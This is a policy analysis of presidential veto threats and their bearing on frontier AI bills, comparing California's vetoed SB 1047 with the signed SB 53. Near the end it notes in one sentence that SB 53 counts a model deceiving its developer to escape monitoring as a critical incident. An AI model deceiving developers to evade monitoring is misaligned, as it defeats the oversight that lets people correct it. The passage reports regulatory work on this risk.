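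Letters are much harder to trace. Kernell could find no collection of them comparable to his collection of SAPs, although some turn up in White House files at presidential libraries. The gap matters for AI because most AI bills in Congress never leave committee. If a chair shelved one of them because of a letter, a search of SAPs would not reveal it.

### From support to a veto threat

Legislators and lobbyists watch for small differences in a SAP's wording. The examples below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and from two Office of Management and Budget statements on the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, *Statement of Administration Policy H.R. 3838* (2025) and *Statement of Administration Policy S. 1071* (2025). The example of plain opposition comes from LegiStorm, a service that tracks Congress.

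| Position | Real example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to sign | S. 1071, defence (2025): "he would sign it into law" | Little, unless the text changes |
| Strong support | S. 1793, HIV treatment (2009): "strongly supports Senate passage" | Requests for improvements |
| Support for the aim | H.R. 3838, section on military academies (2025): "supports the intent" | Objections to the method |
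| Opposition | H.R. 9456, farming and foreign adversaries (2024): "The Administration opposes" | Signature or veto |
| Strong opposition | H.R. 3463, election funding (2011): "strongly opposes House passage" | Signature or veto, with a veto more plausible |
| Senior-advisers threat | H.R. 3010, federal regulation (2011): "his senior advisors would recommend that he veto the bill" | The president can reject the advice |
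| Presidential threat | H.R. 2, health care repeal (2011): "he would veto it" | Signature if Congress changes the bill |

In a SAP on a long bill, the administration can object to dozens of sections and still want the bill to pass. The two SAPs of September 2025 on the House and Senate defence bills contained many objections, some constitutional. In December, the administration strongly supported the negotiated version, and the president signed it.

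When a SAP opposes a bill without mentioning a veto, it is unclear whether the president would veto the bill. Budget office officials described such opposition to Kernell as a veto "watch" rather than a "warning", terms that weather forecasters use for a possible storm and an expected one. Kernell therefore left SAPs that expressed only opposition out of his collection. Circular A-19 has similar wording for agencies. A veto "would be considered" if the budget office classifies a bill as not in accord with the president's programme, but the president has not committed himself to one.

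The president can also sign a bill and then resist part of it. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Trump objected to a section on budget requests and said his administration would interpret it as not limiting his powers. An objection in a SAP can give Congress early notice of such resistance.

Even a presidential veto threat applies only to a particular version of a bill, so the president can sign the bill without breaking his word if Congress removes the provision he objected to. The Office of Management and Budget began underlining veto threats during the 2003–2005 Congress to make them easy to find.

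### Kernell's archive

Political scientists long relied on press reports and presidents' speeches for evidence on veto threats. Kernell discovered that two senior budget office officials had kept SAPs dating back to 1985 for their own reference. They removed confidential notes and gave him copies of the SAPs that mentioned a veto. He added later ones from the office's website, and his archive contains 937 SAPs from 1985 to 2004 that threaten a veto.

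Kernell estimates that about a third of all statements of administration policy (SAPs) contain veto threats. He calculated the share from SAPs posted online between 1997 and 2004, so it may not hold for earlier years. The number of threats also varied greatly with party control. The archive contains 195 threats from 1991–92, when a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress, and none from 1993–94, when Democrats controlled both branches.

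For 1991–92, Kernell compared the SAPs with reports by the Associated Press and *CQ Weekly Report*, a magazine that covered Congress. He found that 37 bills, 19 percent of all those threatened with a veto, were threatened only in a SAP. About 28 percent of the threatened bills were not threatened in any SAP, partly because presidents also make threats in public remarks and in letters to committees. Counting opposition to AI bills therefore requires both SAPs and news reports.

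### AI in recent statements

No statement of administration policy (SAP) appears to have addressed a frontier AI bill since 2023. The White House's official list of SAPs has more than 150 entries from January 2025 to mid-June 2026, and none of their titles refers to a frontier AI bill or a bill on chip exports. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, shows ten SAPs from the months around the January 2025 change of administration, and none concerns an AI bill.

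AI comes up instead in SAPs on much larger bills. The White House issued two on H.R. 1, the 2025 tax and spending bill, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of the bill. The moratorium would have restricted state regulation without imposing duties on developers. The defence bills contain more provisions on the government's own use of AI. Besides the two SAPs already quoted, the budget office issued *Statement of Administration Policy S. 2296* (2025) on the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2026 and *Statement of Administration Policy H.R. 8800* (2026) on the House's bill for fiscal year 2027.

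| Date | Bill | Wording on AI | Provision concerned | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | H.R. 3838, House defence bill for 2026 | "incorporation of artificial intelligence" | None; a general remark on military investment | Replaced by S. 1071 |
| 9 September 2025 | S. 2296, Senate defence bill for 2026 | "incorporation of artificial intelligence" | None; the same remark, with nothing on chip exports | Replaced by S. 1071 |
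| 9 December 2025 | S. 1071, final defence bill for 2026 | No mention of AI; "strongly supports passage" of the bill | None | Signed 18 December 2025 |
| 21 July 2026 | H.R. 8800, House defence bill for 2027 | "opposes section 1524" | Military policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems | House passed the bill; final text pending in early December 2026 |

The administration opposed only one AI provision in these four documents, Section 1524. It would make the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The department would have to measure qualities such as the degree of "human involvement" and accept limits on AI systems that help commanders make decisions. The administration objected that the language was imprecise, that such qualities are hard to measure, and that the requirements would slow the introduction of new weapons.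 Industry could make the same complaints about a frontier AI bill, but this section would bind a government department, not AI developers.

The wording was also fairly mild. The administration "opposes" section 1524, while in the same SAP it "strongly opposes" sections on foreign shipyards and space-based missile interceptors. It did not threaten a veto over any of these sections, and it expected to work with Congress to resolve its concerns before the bill reached the president.

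Objections like this are routine in SAPs on defence bills. Wiedekind (2023), in *Preemptive Action*, coded SAPs on these bills from 1985 to 2020 section by section and found that most expressed strong opposition. The objection to section 1524 is therefore weak evidence of special hostility to AI rules.

The administration's silence on chip exports is more surprising. In early September 2025 ITI (2025), a technology trade association, complained that a package of amendments to the Senate defence bill included the GAIN AI Act. The SAP on that bill, issued at about the same time, has nine pages of comments but does not mention the act. White House officials may have been undecided, or the budget office may have been commenting on the committee's text without the amendments. The White House later backed the successful campaign to remove the act from the bill, so its omission from the SAP did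 not mean the administration would accept it.

In July 2026 the budget office again left chip exports out of its statement of administration policy (SAP) on the House defence bill. By August the White House opposed three chip bills, according to Semafor, and conservative groups were asking House leaders to include them in the final version of the defence bill. The SAPs did not show the administration's position on chip exports in either year.

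### Why frontier AI bills have not drawn one

The simplest explanation is that the budget office normally waits until a bill is close to a floor vote, and few AI bills have got that far. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which opens with a title on frontier AI, was still a discussion draft when its sponsors circulated it in June 2026 (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act, a chip bill, had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, but a committee vote does not usually prompt a statement of administration policy.

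Timing does not explain every case. On 12 January 2026 the House took up the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology, such as advanced chips, over a network (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the bill and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, but the White House list contains no SAP on it. The administration may have had no objection. The House also used suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Overriding a veto requires the same majority, so a veto threat would have had little force in that chamber.

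In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress general recommendations for a national AI law, which covered seven areas, including the preemption of some state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Such recommendations could influence a bill while it was being drafted, well before the administration would normally issue a SAP.

Party control probably matters too. Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, and their leaders had little reason to schedule a vote on an AI bill that a Republican president would threaten to veto. From January 2027, Democratic leaders can bring a frontier AI bill to the floor over his objections. If they do, the administration will have a clear reason to issue its first SAP on such a bill.

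## What studies of Congress find about veto threats

No president has threatened to veto a frontier AI bill in a statement of administration policy (SAP), so evidence about the effect of such a threat has to come from other legislation. Political scientists who have followed hundreds of threatened bills and provisions through Congress find that it usually makes concessions after a threat, but it is much harder to establish how much Congress would have conceded anyway.

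### Threats and concessions, 1945–1992

Cameron and colleagues, who tested the formal models of veto threats on 443 bills, also recorded what Congress did after each threat. They started with 2,284 bills of some importance that Congress sent to presidents from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush, excluding any it had passed again after a veto. Because vetoes are rare, they studied all 162 vetoed bills but only a random sample of 281 signed ones. They searched presidents' published papers, the yearly *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* and two newspapers for threats, counting any statement in which the president, or an official who clearly knew his intentions, said or implied that he would veto the bill.

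Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the 443 bills. Coders compared the president's objections with later changes to each bill and recorded whether Congress had met none, some or all of them.

| Objections that Congress met | Threatened bills in the sample | Signed | Vetoed | Estimated share of all threatened bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0 | 33 | 10% |
| Some | 63 | 27 | 36 | 64% |
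| All | 10 | 10 | 0 | 26% |

The last column shows the paper's counts after applying its sampling weights, which correct for a sample that includes every vetoed bill but few of the signed ones. The weighted veto rate is about 21 percent for threatened bills (65 percent without the weights) and about 5 percent for bills that drew no threat. Congress made at least some concession on about 90 percent of threatened bills.

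In this sample, the president vetoed all 33 threatened bills on which Congress had conceded nothing, and Congress overrode only six of those vetoes. The coding may slightly exaggerate this pattern. The coders identified concessions partly from presidents' signing messages, and a president who signs a bill he once threatened to veto has good reason to claim that he won something.

The 90 percent figure is also less precise than it looks, because more than half of the total weight falls on 11 ordinary bills that presidents threatened and then signed. Each of these bills represents many similar ones outside the sample. If the coders had found no concession on four of the 11, the estimate would drop to about 69 percent.

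A more serious problem is that the study did not measure how often Congress dropped similar provisions that had drawn no threat. Congress rewrites many bills before passing them, whether or not the president objects, so we can't tell how many of the concessions the threats caused. Cameron and colleagues also excluded bills that Congress never passed, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether threats stopped some of them.

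### Riders on spending bills

Hassell and Kernell (2016) had a comparison group in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, their study of policy provisions that members of Congress attach to spending bills. One common type of rider forbids an agency to spend money on a particular action. According to *Congressional Power over Executive Branch*, putting such a provision in a spending bill makes it harder for the president to veto.

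One study traced 989 riders to annual spending bills from 1985 to 2008. The president had threatened a veto over some of them in a Statement of Administration Policy (SAP). Controlling for other differences between the riders, a threat cut a rider's chance of surviving to final passage from 82 to 42 percent.

Almost all of the effect arose in the Senate. In their summary for the LSE's blog on American politics, Hassell and Kernell report that threats had little or no effect in the House. The House Appropriations Committee wrote 224 of the 261 threatened riders they list. A united House majority can pass a spending bill without any votes from the president's party, so it has little reason to drop a rider at that stage.

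The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a bill, so the president's allies can hold up a spending bill even when they are in the minority. They learn from a veto threat which riders the president most wants to stop. Hassell and Kernell estimate that a threat made a filibuster, the use of extended debate to block a bill, 14 percent more likely and made the Senate 15 percent more likely to remove the rider.

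Senate leaders often avoid the fight, though. A threat made them 25 percent more likely to depart from the normal procedure for passing a bill. Under a threat, the Senate was also 19 percent more likely to fail to agree on its own version and leave the matter to the final negotiations with the House. Negotiators commonly combine several spending bills into one package, called an omnibus. They need a package that both chambers will pass and the president will sign, and dropping a disputed rider is an easy way to get one.

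Opponents of a rider can also argue that it violates Senate Rule XVI, which prohibits new legislation in spending bills (Wallner, 2018, *How to spot policy riders in appropriations bills*). The rule may help explain why the Senate removes more riders than the House, but it also applies to riders that face no veto threat, so it can't by itself account for the effect of a threat.

The difference between the chambers also hints at how threats work. If threats worked mainly because the majority learned from them what the president would sign, a House majority should respond too. The results fit better with the idea that a threat gives the president's scattered allies a common position. But they aren't conclusive, because House leaders may keep a rider they expect to lose so they can trade it away later.

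Presidents sometimes threaten to veto bills over riders even when their own party controls Congress. The riders in Hassell and Kernell's list average 22 per two-year Congress under both unified and divided government. This is surprising because other veto threats are much rarer under unified government. However, all the unified-government threats came from one president, George W. Bush.

Bush threatened vetoes over 40 riders in the 2003–2004 Congress but, as Kernell notes, vetoed nothing in those two years. The lack of vetoes could mean that Congress removed the riders or that Bush signed bills that still contained some of them.

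### Bills that reached the president

A standalone AI bill is more like an authorization bill, which sets policy or creates programmes, than a spending bill. Guenther and Kernell studied 844 authorization bills that presidents threatened to veto in SAPs between 1985 and 2016. Congress sent 186 of them to the president, who signed 133. Eight more became law after Congress overrode a veto, bringing the total to 141, or 17 percent of the threatened bills.

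Guenther and Kernell then examined the 186 bills one provision at a time. Researchers on Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric* project coded each version of a bill as it moved through Congress to see whether a disputed provision survived and where it changed.

Guenther and Kernell found that about half of the threatened provisions did not survive, a much larger share than among comparable provisions that drew no threat. The chambers differed here too, with the House more likely to introduce and pass provisions that the president opposed and the Senate more likely to accommodate him. Two studies of different kinds of legislation thus suggest that the Senate is more accommodating, but they are not fully independent because they share an author and took their threats from the same source.

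The low survival rate of threatened bills is harder to interpret. More than three-quarters of the 844 never reached the president, compared with 58 percent of unthreatened bills that passed their first chamber. The difference between these figures is not necessarily the effect of a threat.

The two rates are not directly comparable, however, because the one for unthreatened bills leaves out any that failed before passing a chamber. The rate for threatened bills includes those early failures, since the budget office often issues a SAP before the first floor vote. If 100 of the 844 threatened bills had failed in their first chamber, 75 percent of the rest would have failed later. If about 400 had, the later failure rate would be 58 percent, the same as for unthreatened bills. The real number is probably well below 400, because leaders seldom hold a vote they expect to lose. Threatened bills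 probably did fail more often, but the gap is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

The finding about provisions has a different limitation, because it covers only bills that Congress finished. Congress is probably most willing to soften a bill when it wants the bill to become law, so the share of provisions removed may well be lower among all threatened bills. But a bill's death in committee was a complete success for a president who wanted the entire bill to fail, and the count of removed provisions leaves that out.

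### How presidents choose what to threaten

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because threatened bills already differ from the rest. Suppose Congress removes 60 percent of riders with weak support and 10 percent of the others, whatever the president says. A president who threatens only the weakly supported riders will appear to raise the removal rate from 10 to 60 percent, even though his threats have changed nothing.

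The distortion can also make threats look less effective than they are. A president may see no need to threaten a rider that Congress will drop anyway and may save his threats for those with strong support. Statistical controls help with both problems, but a White House in daily contact with Congress knows things about a rider's prospects that no researcher has recorded.

The link between veto threats and filibusters does not remove this doubt. Hassell and Kernell argue that a threat prompts the president's allies in the Senate to resist a rider. But those senators may have already planned to resist it and asked the White House to support them. A filibuster and the rider's removal would still follow the threat, but the threat would have done less to cause them.

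Some threatened bills were never meant to become law. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, describe bills that a party passes mainly to prove its commitment to its most active supporters. Their best-known example is the Republican campaign against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. Republicans voted for 54 full or partial repeals in the four years after they won the House in 2010, with no chance of enacting any while Obama was president.

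A president will naturally threaten to veto bills whose sponsors never expected them to pass. When those bills fail, each looks like a successful threat in a dataset. Such bills probably account for some of the 658 threatened bills that never reached the president, and perhaps a growing number in recent years.

Override votes show a similar pattern. Cameron and Gibson found that 24 of the 40 override attempts that failed in the House between 1975 and 2018 fell at least 29 votes short. The older models predict that members will try to override a veto only if they have some chance of success. Cameron and Gibson conclude that these models still explain most policy outcomes but miss much of what members now do for an audience.

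Presidents have also come to threaten vetoes more often. The Congressional Research Service found a veto threat in 24 percent of the Statements of Administration Policy it examined from the George W. Bush administration and 48 percent of those from the Obama administration. Obama had threatened to veto 59 bills in 2016 by early November. Kernell warns that threats may lose credibility with overuse. An average for 1985 to 2016 could therefore overstate the effect of a recent threat.

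### Changes that no one records

Most of these studies compare a bill before and after a veto threat, so they miss concessions made in anticipation of one. If the sponsor of a federal AI bill left a licensing requirement out of the first draft to avoid a veto, a researcher would find neither a threat over licensing nor a change to the bill.

*Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) aptly describes the veto as an "ever-present, if unuttered, threat to promoters of bills". Studies of spoken and written threats therefore understate the veto's overall power, though not necessarily the effect of the threats themselves.

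A researcher who relies on SAPs to identify veto threats may also underestimate their effect. A provision that drew a threat only in a committee letter or a speech will count as unthreatened. If Congress removes it because of that threat, the threatened and unthreatened groups will look more alike than they should.

*Veto Rhetoric*, Kernell's 2024 book, brings this research together and includes chapters written with Guenther, Hassell and others. It argues that veto threats make Congress consider a president's objections while members are still writing the legislation. According to the publisher, the book extends the earlier analyses to the Biden presidency. If Kernell is right about timing, studies that begin with a floor vote will miss part of the effect of veto threats.

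One way to detect advance concessions is to compare periods when a legislature faces a possible veto with periods when it doesn't. Congress always faces one, so this comparison isn't possible there. In Germany, the opposition can threaten to veto legislation when the government lacks a majority in the second chamber. Manow and Burkhart (2007) used almost 30 years of federal legislation to test whether German governments restrain themselves when they lack that majority.

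### Repeated threats

Presidents sometimes threaten to veto the same bill more than once. *Presidential Veto Rhetoric* (Kernell and Lewallen, 2025) lists 1,618 threats from 1985 to 2016. *Try, Try Again* (Lewallen, 2025), which uses data that extend to 2022, reports fewer repeated threats under unified government and when different parties controlled the House and Senate. Repeated threats were more common for spending bills and under popular presidents.

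Repeated veto threats are hard to interpret. A president may repeat one because Congress ignored it, or because Congress made one concession and he wants another. Lewallen argues that presidents lose some power when they have to go public repeatedly over one bill, so they avoid it when they can. His results on spending bills are another reason to be cautious about applying the rider study to other legislation.

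The evidence that Congress softens bills after a veto has also become less certain. Cameron looked at important bills that Congress passed again after a veto and compared who voted for each version. The dividing line between supporters and opponents commonly moved towards the president, which suggests that Congress had softened the bill. But Cameron and Gibson describe repeated health care votes that involved no such compromise, so a second attempt at a blocked AI bill may not be milder than the first.

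### Evidence from governors

Most frontier AI laws so far come from states, but research on governors covers veto threats much less than research on presidents does. The main advantage of studying governors is that states have different rules. *Gubernatorial Veto Powers and the Size of Legislative Coalitions* uses differences in override requirements to study how a veto affects lawmaking. It argues that a veto gives a governor power by making the legislature depend on members whose votes it would need for an override, some of whom may be closer to the governor's views than the majority is.

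Budget studies give some support to this argument. PoliSciData summarises one that compared governors' budget requests with the money that legislatures approved between 1987 and 2011. Legislatures accommodated governors more in states where overriding a veto required a larger majority. The benefit was greatest for governors whose preferences were far from the legislature's. Nobody can make this kind of comparison for presidents. However, the study concerns sums of money and does not isolate the effect of veto threats.

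Success over budgets may not extend to regulation. Kousser and Phillips conclude from their work on the 50 states that governors have the advantage in budget negotiations and legislators have it in bargaining over policy bills. A likely reason is that a state has to have a budget, whereas legislators can decline to pass a policy that a governor wants. When a governor opposes an AI bill, however, it is the legislature that wants a new law and the governor who is content to wait, so the legislators' general advantage on policy may be of little use.

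Some states also have a single-subject rule, which limits each bill to one subject. Brown (2012) uses a model and simulations to show that such a rule can make an executive much stronger in bargaining. Under the rule, legislators can't attach an AI measure to an unrelated bill that the governor needs. Members of Congress can and do attach AI measures to the annual defence bill, so a governor may be better placed than a president to refuse one.

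*Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?* indicates that governors who face similar institutional constraints act in similar ways. That is a reason to compare AI vetoes across states, though there are still too few for a statistical test.

### From riders to AI bills

The samples in the three main studies end in 1992, 2008 and 2016, before Congress had any frontier AI bills to consider. Applying their results to AI means assuming that frontier AI bills resemble the legislation the studies covered. The resemblance is strongest for an AI provision inside a larger bill and weakest for a bill that would create a complete system of regulation.

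A rider is a small part of a bill that Congress needs to pass, so negotiators can delete it and still enact almost everything else. In a frontier AI bill, the safety plans, incident reports and audits are the whole purpose. If the president objects only to the audits, Congress can remove them and keep the rest, much as it would with a rider. But if he objects to imposing any binding duty on developers, the deletions needed to satisfy him would leave no bill worth passing.

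Counting provisions can also be misleading because some matter much more than others. Suppose a president threatens an AI bill over four provisions and Congress removes two. He has had about average success by Guenther and Kernell's measure. Developers would still face nearly all of the original burden if the two were short deadlines for paperwork, but the bill might have few binding requirements left if they were the audit requirement and the fines.

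Vetoing a large spending bill can interrupt government funding, which hurts the president as well as Congress. If he vetoes an AI bill, existing law stays in place, which may be exactly what he wants. His threat to veto an AI bill should therefore be easier to believe, but he also has less reason to accept a compromise. Threats against AI bills should probably produce fewer negotiated changes and more failed bills than threats against riders.

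Riders to annual spending bills also usually last only as long as the funding does. Members who give one up can try again the next year, and a president who accepts one can oppose it when it comes up for renewal. A frontier AI law would normally stay in force until Congress changed it, so both sides would have more at stake, which may make concessions harder to get.

Chip-export measures in the defence bill are much closer to riders. The removal of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 fits the pattern of controversial provisions disappearing from must-pass bills in the last stages. But the removal is not evidence for the measured effect of a veto threat, because the White House worked through lobbying.

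The Senate route could matter a great deal for AI from January 2027. Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so they may need up to four Republican votes to end debate on a frontier AI bill. A veto threat from a Republican president could help dissuade Republican senators from providing those votes. If it did, the bill would fail without a veto, and it would be hard to tell whether the threat had stopped it or the senators would have blocked it anyway.

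Divided government also makes vetoes themselves more likely. Cameron counted an average of about 3.5 ordinary vetoes per Congress under unified government between 1950 and 2008, and a little over 12 under divided government. The number rose by about one for each percentage point by which the opposition's share of House seats exceeded half. With 259 Democrats in the House, his formula gives about 17 vetoes in two years. That is probably too high, because Guenther and Kernell report a sharp fall in vetoes over the three decades before their study. Under divided government, the veto rate for the most important laws reached 20 percent between 1945 and 1992, and a binding federal law on frontier AI might well be important enough to belong in that group.

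Not every veto follows from a disagreement over policy. The first two bills Trump vetoed in his second term concerned a water project in Colorado and a Florida tribe's reservation. Both had passed by voice vote without opposition. The White House said it was fighting wasteful spending, but Legal Planet's *Veto trouble* (2026) cites Trump's social media posts and news coverage as signs that he was punishing political opponents. The sponsor of an AI bill could not avoid such a veto by softening the bill's text.

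The studies of Congress are least useful for the states where governors have opposed frontier AI bills from their own party. Only 12 of the 106 threatened bills in Cameron and colleagues' sample came under unified government, and Congress made concessions on six of them. Governors also have no equivalent of the SAP, and few state legislatures have a rule like the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which lets a minority block a bill the president has threatened to veto. A governor who opposes an AI bill in California or New York has to persuade legislators in their own party directly or be ready to veto the bill.

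## Vetoed AI bills and what followed: California and Virginia

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that a legislature controlled by his own party had passed. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Many of the legislators were also the same both times, so the two bills are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the short history of AI vetoes. Virginia's governor vetoed a different kind of AI bill in March 2025, and the state's legislature does not seem to have passed anything like it since.

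### How SB 1047 changed before it passed

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under an early draft, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that its model would not have a hazardous capability. An amended draft on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, made this test easier to meet. The developer only had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one.

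In June, further amendments removed the exemption altogether, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks, a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. A developer that had taken sensible precautions could meet this standard even if its model later caused harm, but would find it harder to defend an assurance that turned out to be wrong.

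Some amendments weakened the bill, but the June changes also added independent audits, which later became one of the main differences between SB 1047 and its successor.

The bill that reached Newsom covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before putting it to use, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check whether customers planned to train such a model. The governor would appoint five of the nine members of a new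 Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve changes to the computing threshold.

Newsom said little in public while legislators could still change the text. In May 2024, at a generative AI conference in San Francisco, he warned against over-regulating the technology but did not threaten a veto. His clearest hint came on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, where he said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers. Both chambers had passed the final text almost three weeks earlier, so it was too late for a veto threat to change it. If he had raised this concern in June, Wiener could have tried to address it. Newsom may have said more in private, or he may not have made up his mind.

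### The votes and the missing override

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of all elected members in each house, which is 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but not in the Assembly. The table combines vote records from LegiScan's *Votes*, LegiScan's *CA SB53*, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* and the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

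| Vote | Senate (27 needed to override) | Assembly (54 needed to override) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first Senate vote, May 2024 | 32–1 | – |
| SB 1047, final votes, August 2024 | 30–9 | 48–16 |
| SB 53, first Senate vote, May 2025 | 37–0 | – |
| SB 53, final votes, September 2025 | 29–8 | 59 in favour |

SB 1047 received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The shortfall came from the 16 seats that recorded no vote rather than the 16 members who voted no. Three-quarters of the 64 members who voted supported the bill. Congress counts only members who vote, so under its rule 43 votes would have been enough.

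Neither chamber tried to override the veto. The last action listed in CalMatters' *SB 1047* is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". To override it, Assembly leaders would have needed all 48 supporters and six of the members who had not voted, and every Democrat in that group would have had to vote against a governor of their own party. Some of the 48 might not have voted to override, since it is easier to vote for a bill when the governor may veto it anyway.

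The calendar made an override even less likely. The Legislature had finished its regular work at the end of August, and members would have had to return to Sacramento about five weeks before an election. California legislators have also not overridden a governor since around 1980. It was easier for Wiener to write another bill, and he introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025.

### What Newsom objected to

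In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

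He accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. He thought a law for California alone might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, but he wanted a bill based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

In his veto message, Newsom did not specifically object to audits, shutdown capability, damages or the new board. A legislator who took the message literally might have written a bill that also covered small models in sensitive uses. SB 53 instead kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test that spares smaller companies most of the duties. Newsom signed it, which suggests that the choice of models was not his decisive objection, or at least that he cared more about how heavy the duties were.

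Newsom's administration announced on the day of the veto that it had enlisted experts to help with AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That announcement influenced the next bill more than most of the veto message did.

### The working group and SB 53

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

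The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) quotes the report's main recommendations. The report says developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks, because they know more about their models than anyone else. It draws a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. It favours incident reporting that is compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and whistleblower protection that extends beyond violations of existing law. It also stresses independent evaluation and warns against thresholds based on company size, since small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

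The version of SB 53 that senators passed 37–0 in May 2025 contained little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. In July, after the report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly cut the bill back on 5 September, a week before its final vote.

The next table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as the privacy committee described it after those cuts.

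| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; some fine-tuned models; operators of computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Kept for large developers; fine-tuning and cluster rules lost |
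| Safety plans | Published protocol that had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Published framework that the developer designs and then has to follow | Kept, but without the outside standard |
| Pre-deployment duties | Test the model, add safeguards, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report by the time of release, with risk assessments from large developers | Ban on risky releases lost; public report added |
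| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required | Lost |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None required | Lost |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue for damages, including punitive damages | Civil penalties only | Lost |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Kept, but slower and narrower; reporting by the public added |
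| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Kept, but for fewer people |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Kept, but much lower |

The most important loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was a safety standard set outside the company. If a developer had released a dangerous model under SB 1047, a court could have decided that its precautions were inadequate. SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to cover certain topics but doesn't specify how safe a model has to be, so a company with modest standards complies as long as it describes them honestly and follows them. The state can still fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

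Suppose a startup with $50 million in annual revenue spends $200 million of its investors' money training a model above the computing threshold. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. Under SB 53, it has to report serious incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish a short notice with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. The startup does not have to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments.

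SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, by which point a report is much less useful as a warning.

Penalties are harder to compare because the two bills apply them to different violations. For the $200 million model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, but only when the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows $1 million, and a developer can be liable just for failing to publish a document. The privacy committee called SB 53's enforcement much more lenient, which is true for serious harm, but SB 53 may be easier to use against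 ordinary breaches.

Some of the additions increase public knowledge. Large developers must regularly give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may run a dangerous system long before selling it. Critical incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt. The state must also publish yearly summaries of incidents, without naming the companies.

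### Why the second bill was weaker

The veto ended SB 1047, but that alone doesn't explain the content of SB 53. The changes between the two bills could have come from fear of another veto, industry lobbying, the working group or Wiener's own second thoughts. The timing of each change helps separate these causes, though not completely.

The privacy committee's list of what the amendments removed from SB 53 does not include the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases or the liability for damages. These provisions were already absent when the last round of lobbying began, and Wiener seems never to have put them in the new bill. He most likely left them out because he expected Newsom to veto them again. This would be an anticipatory concession, which fits the models of repeated vetoes. Since the veto message had not criticised these provisions, Wiener would have been reacting more to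 the veto itself than to its reasoning.

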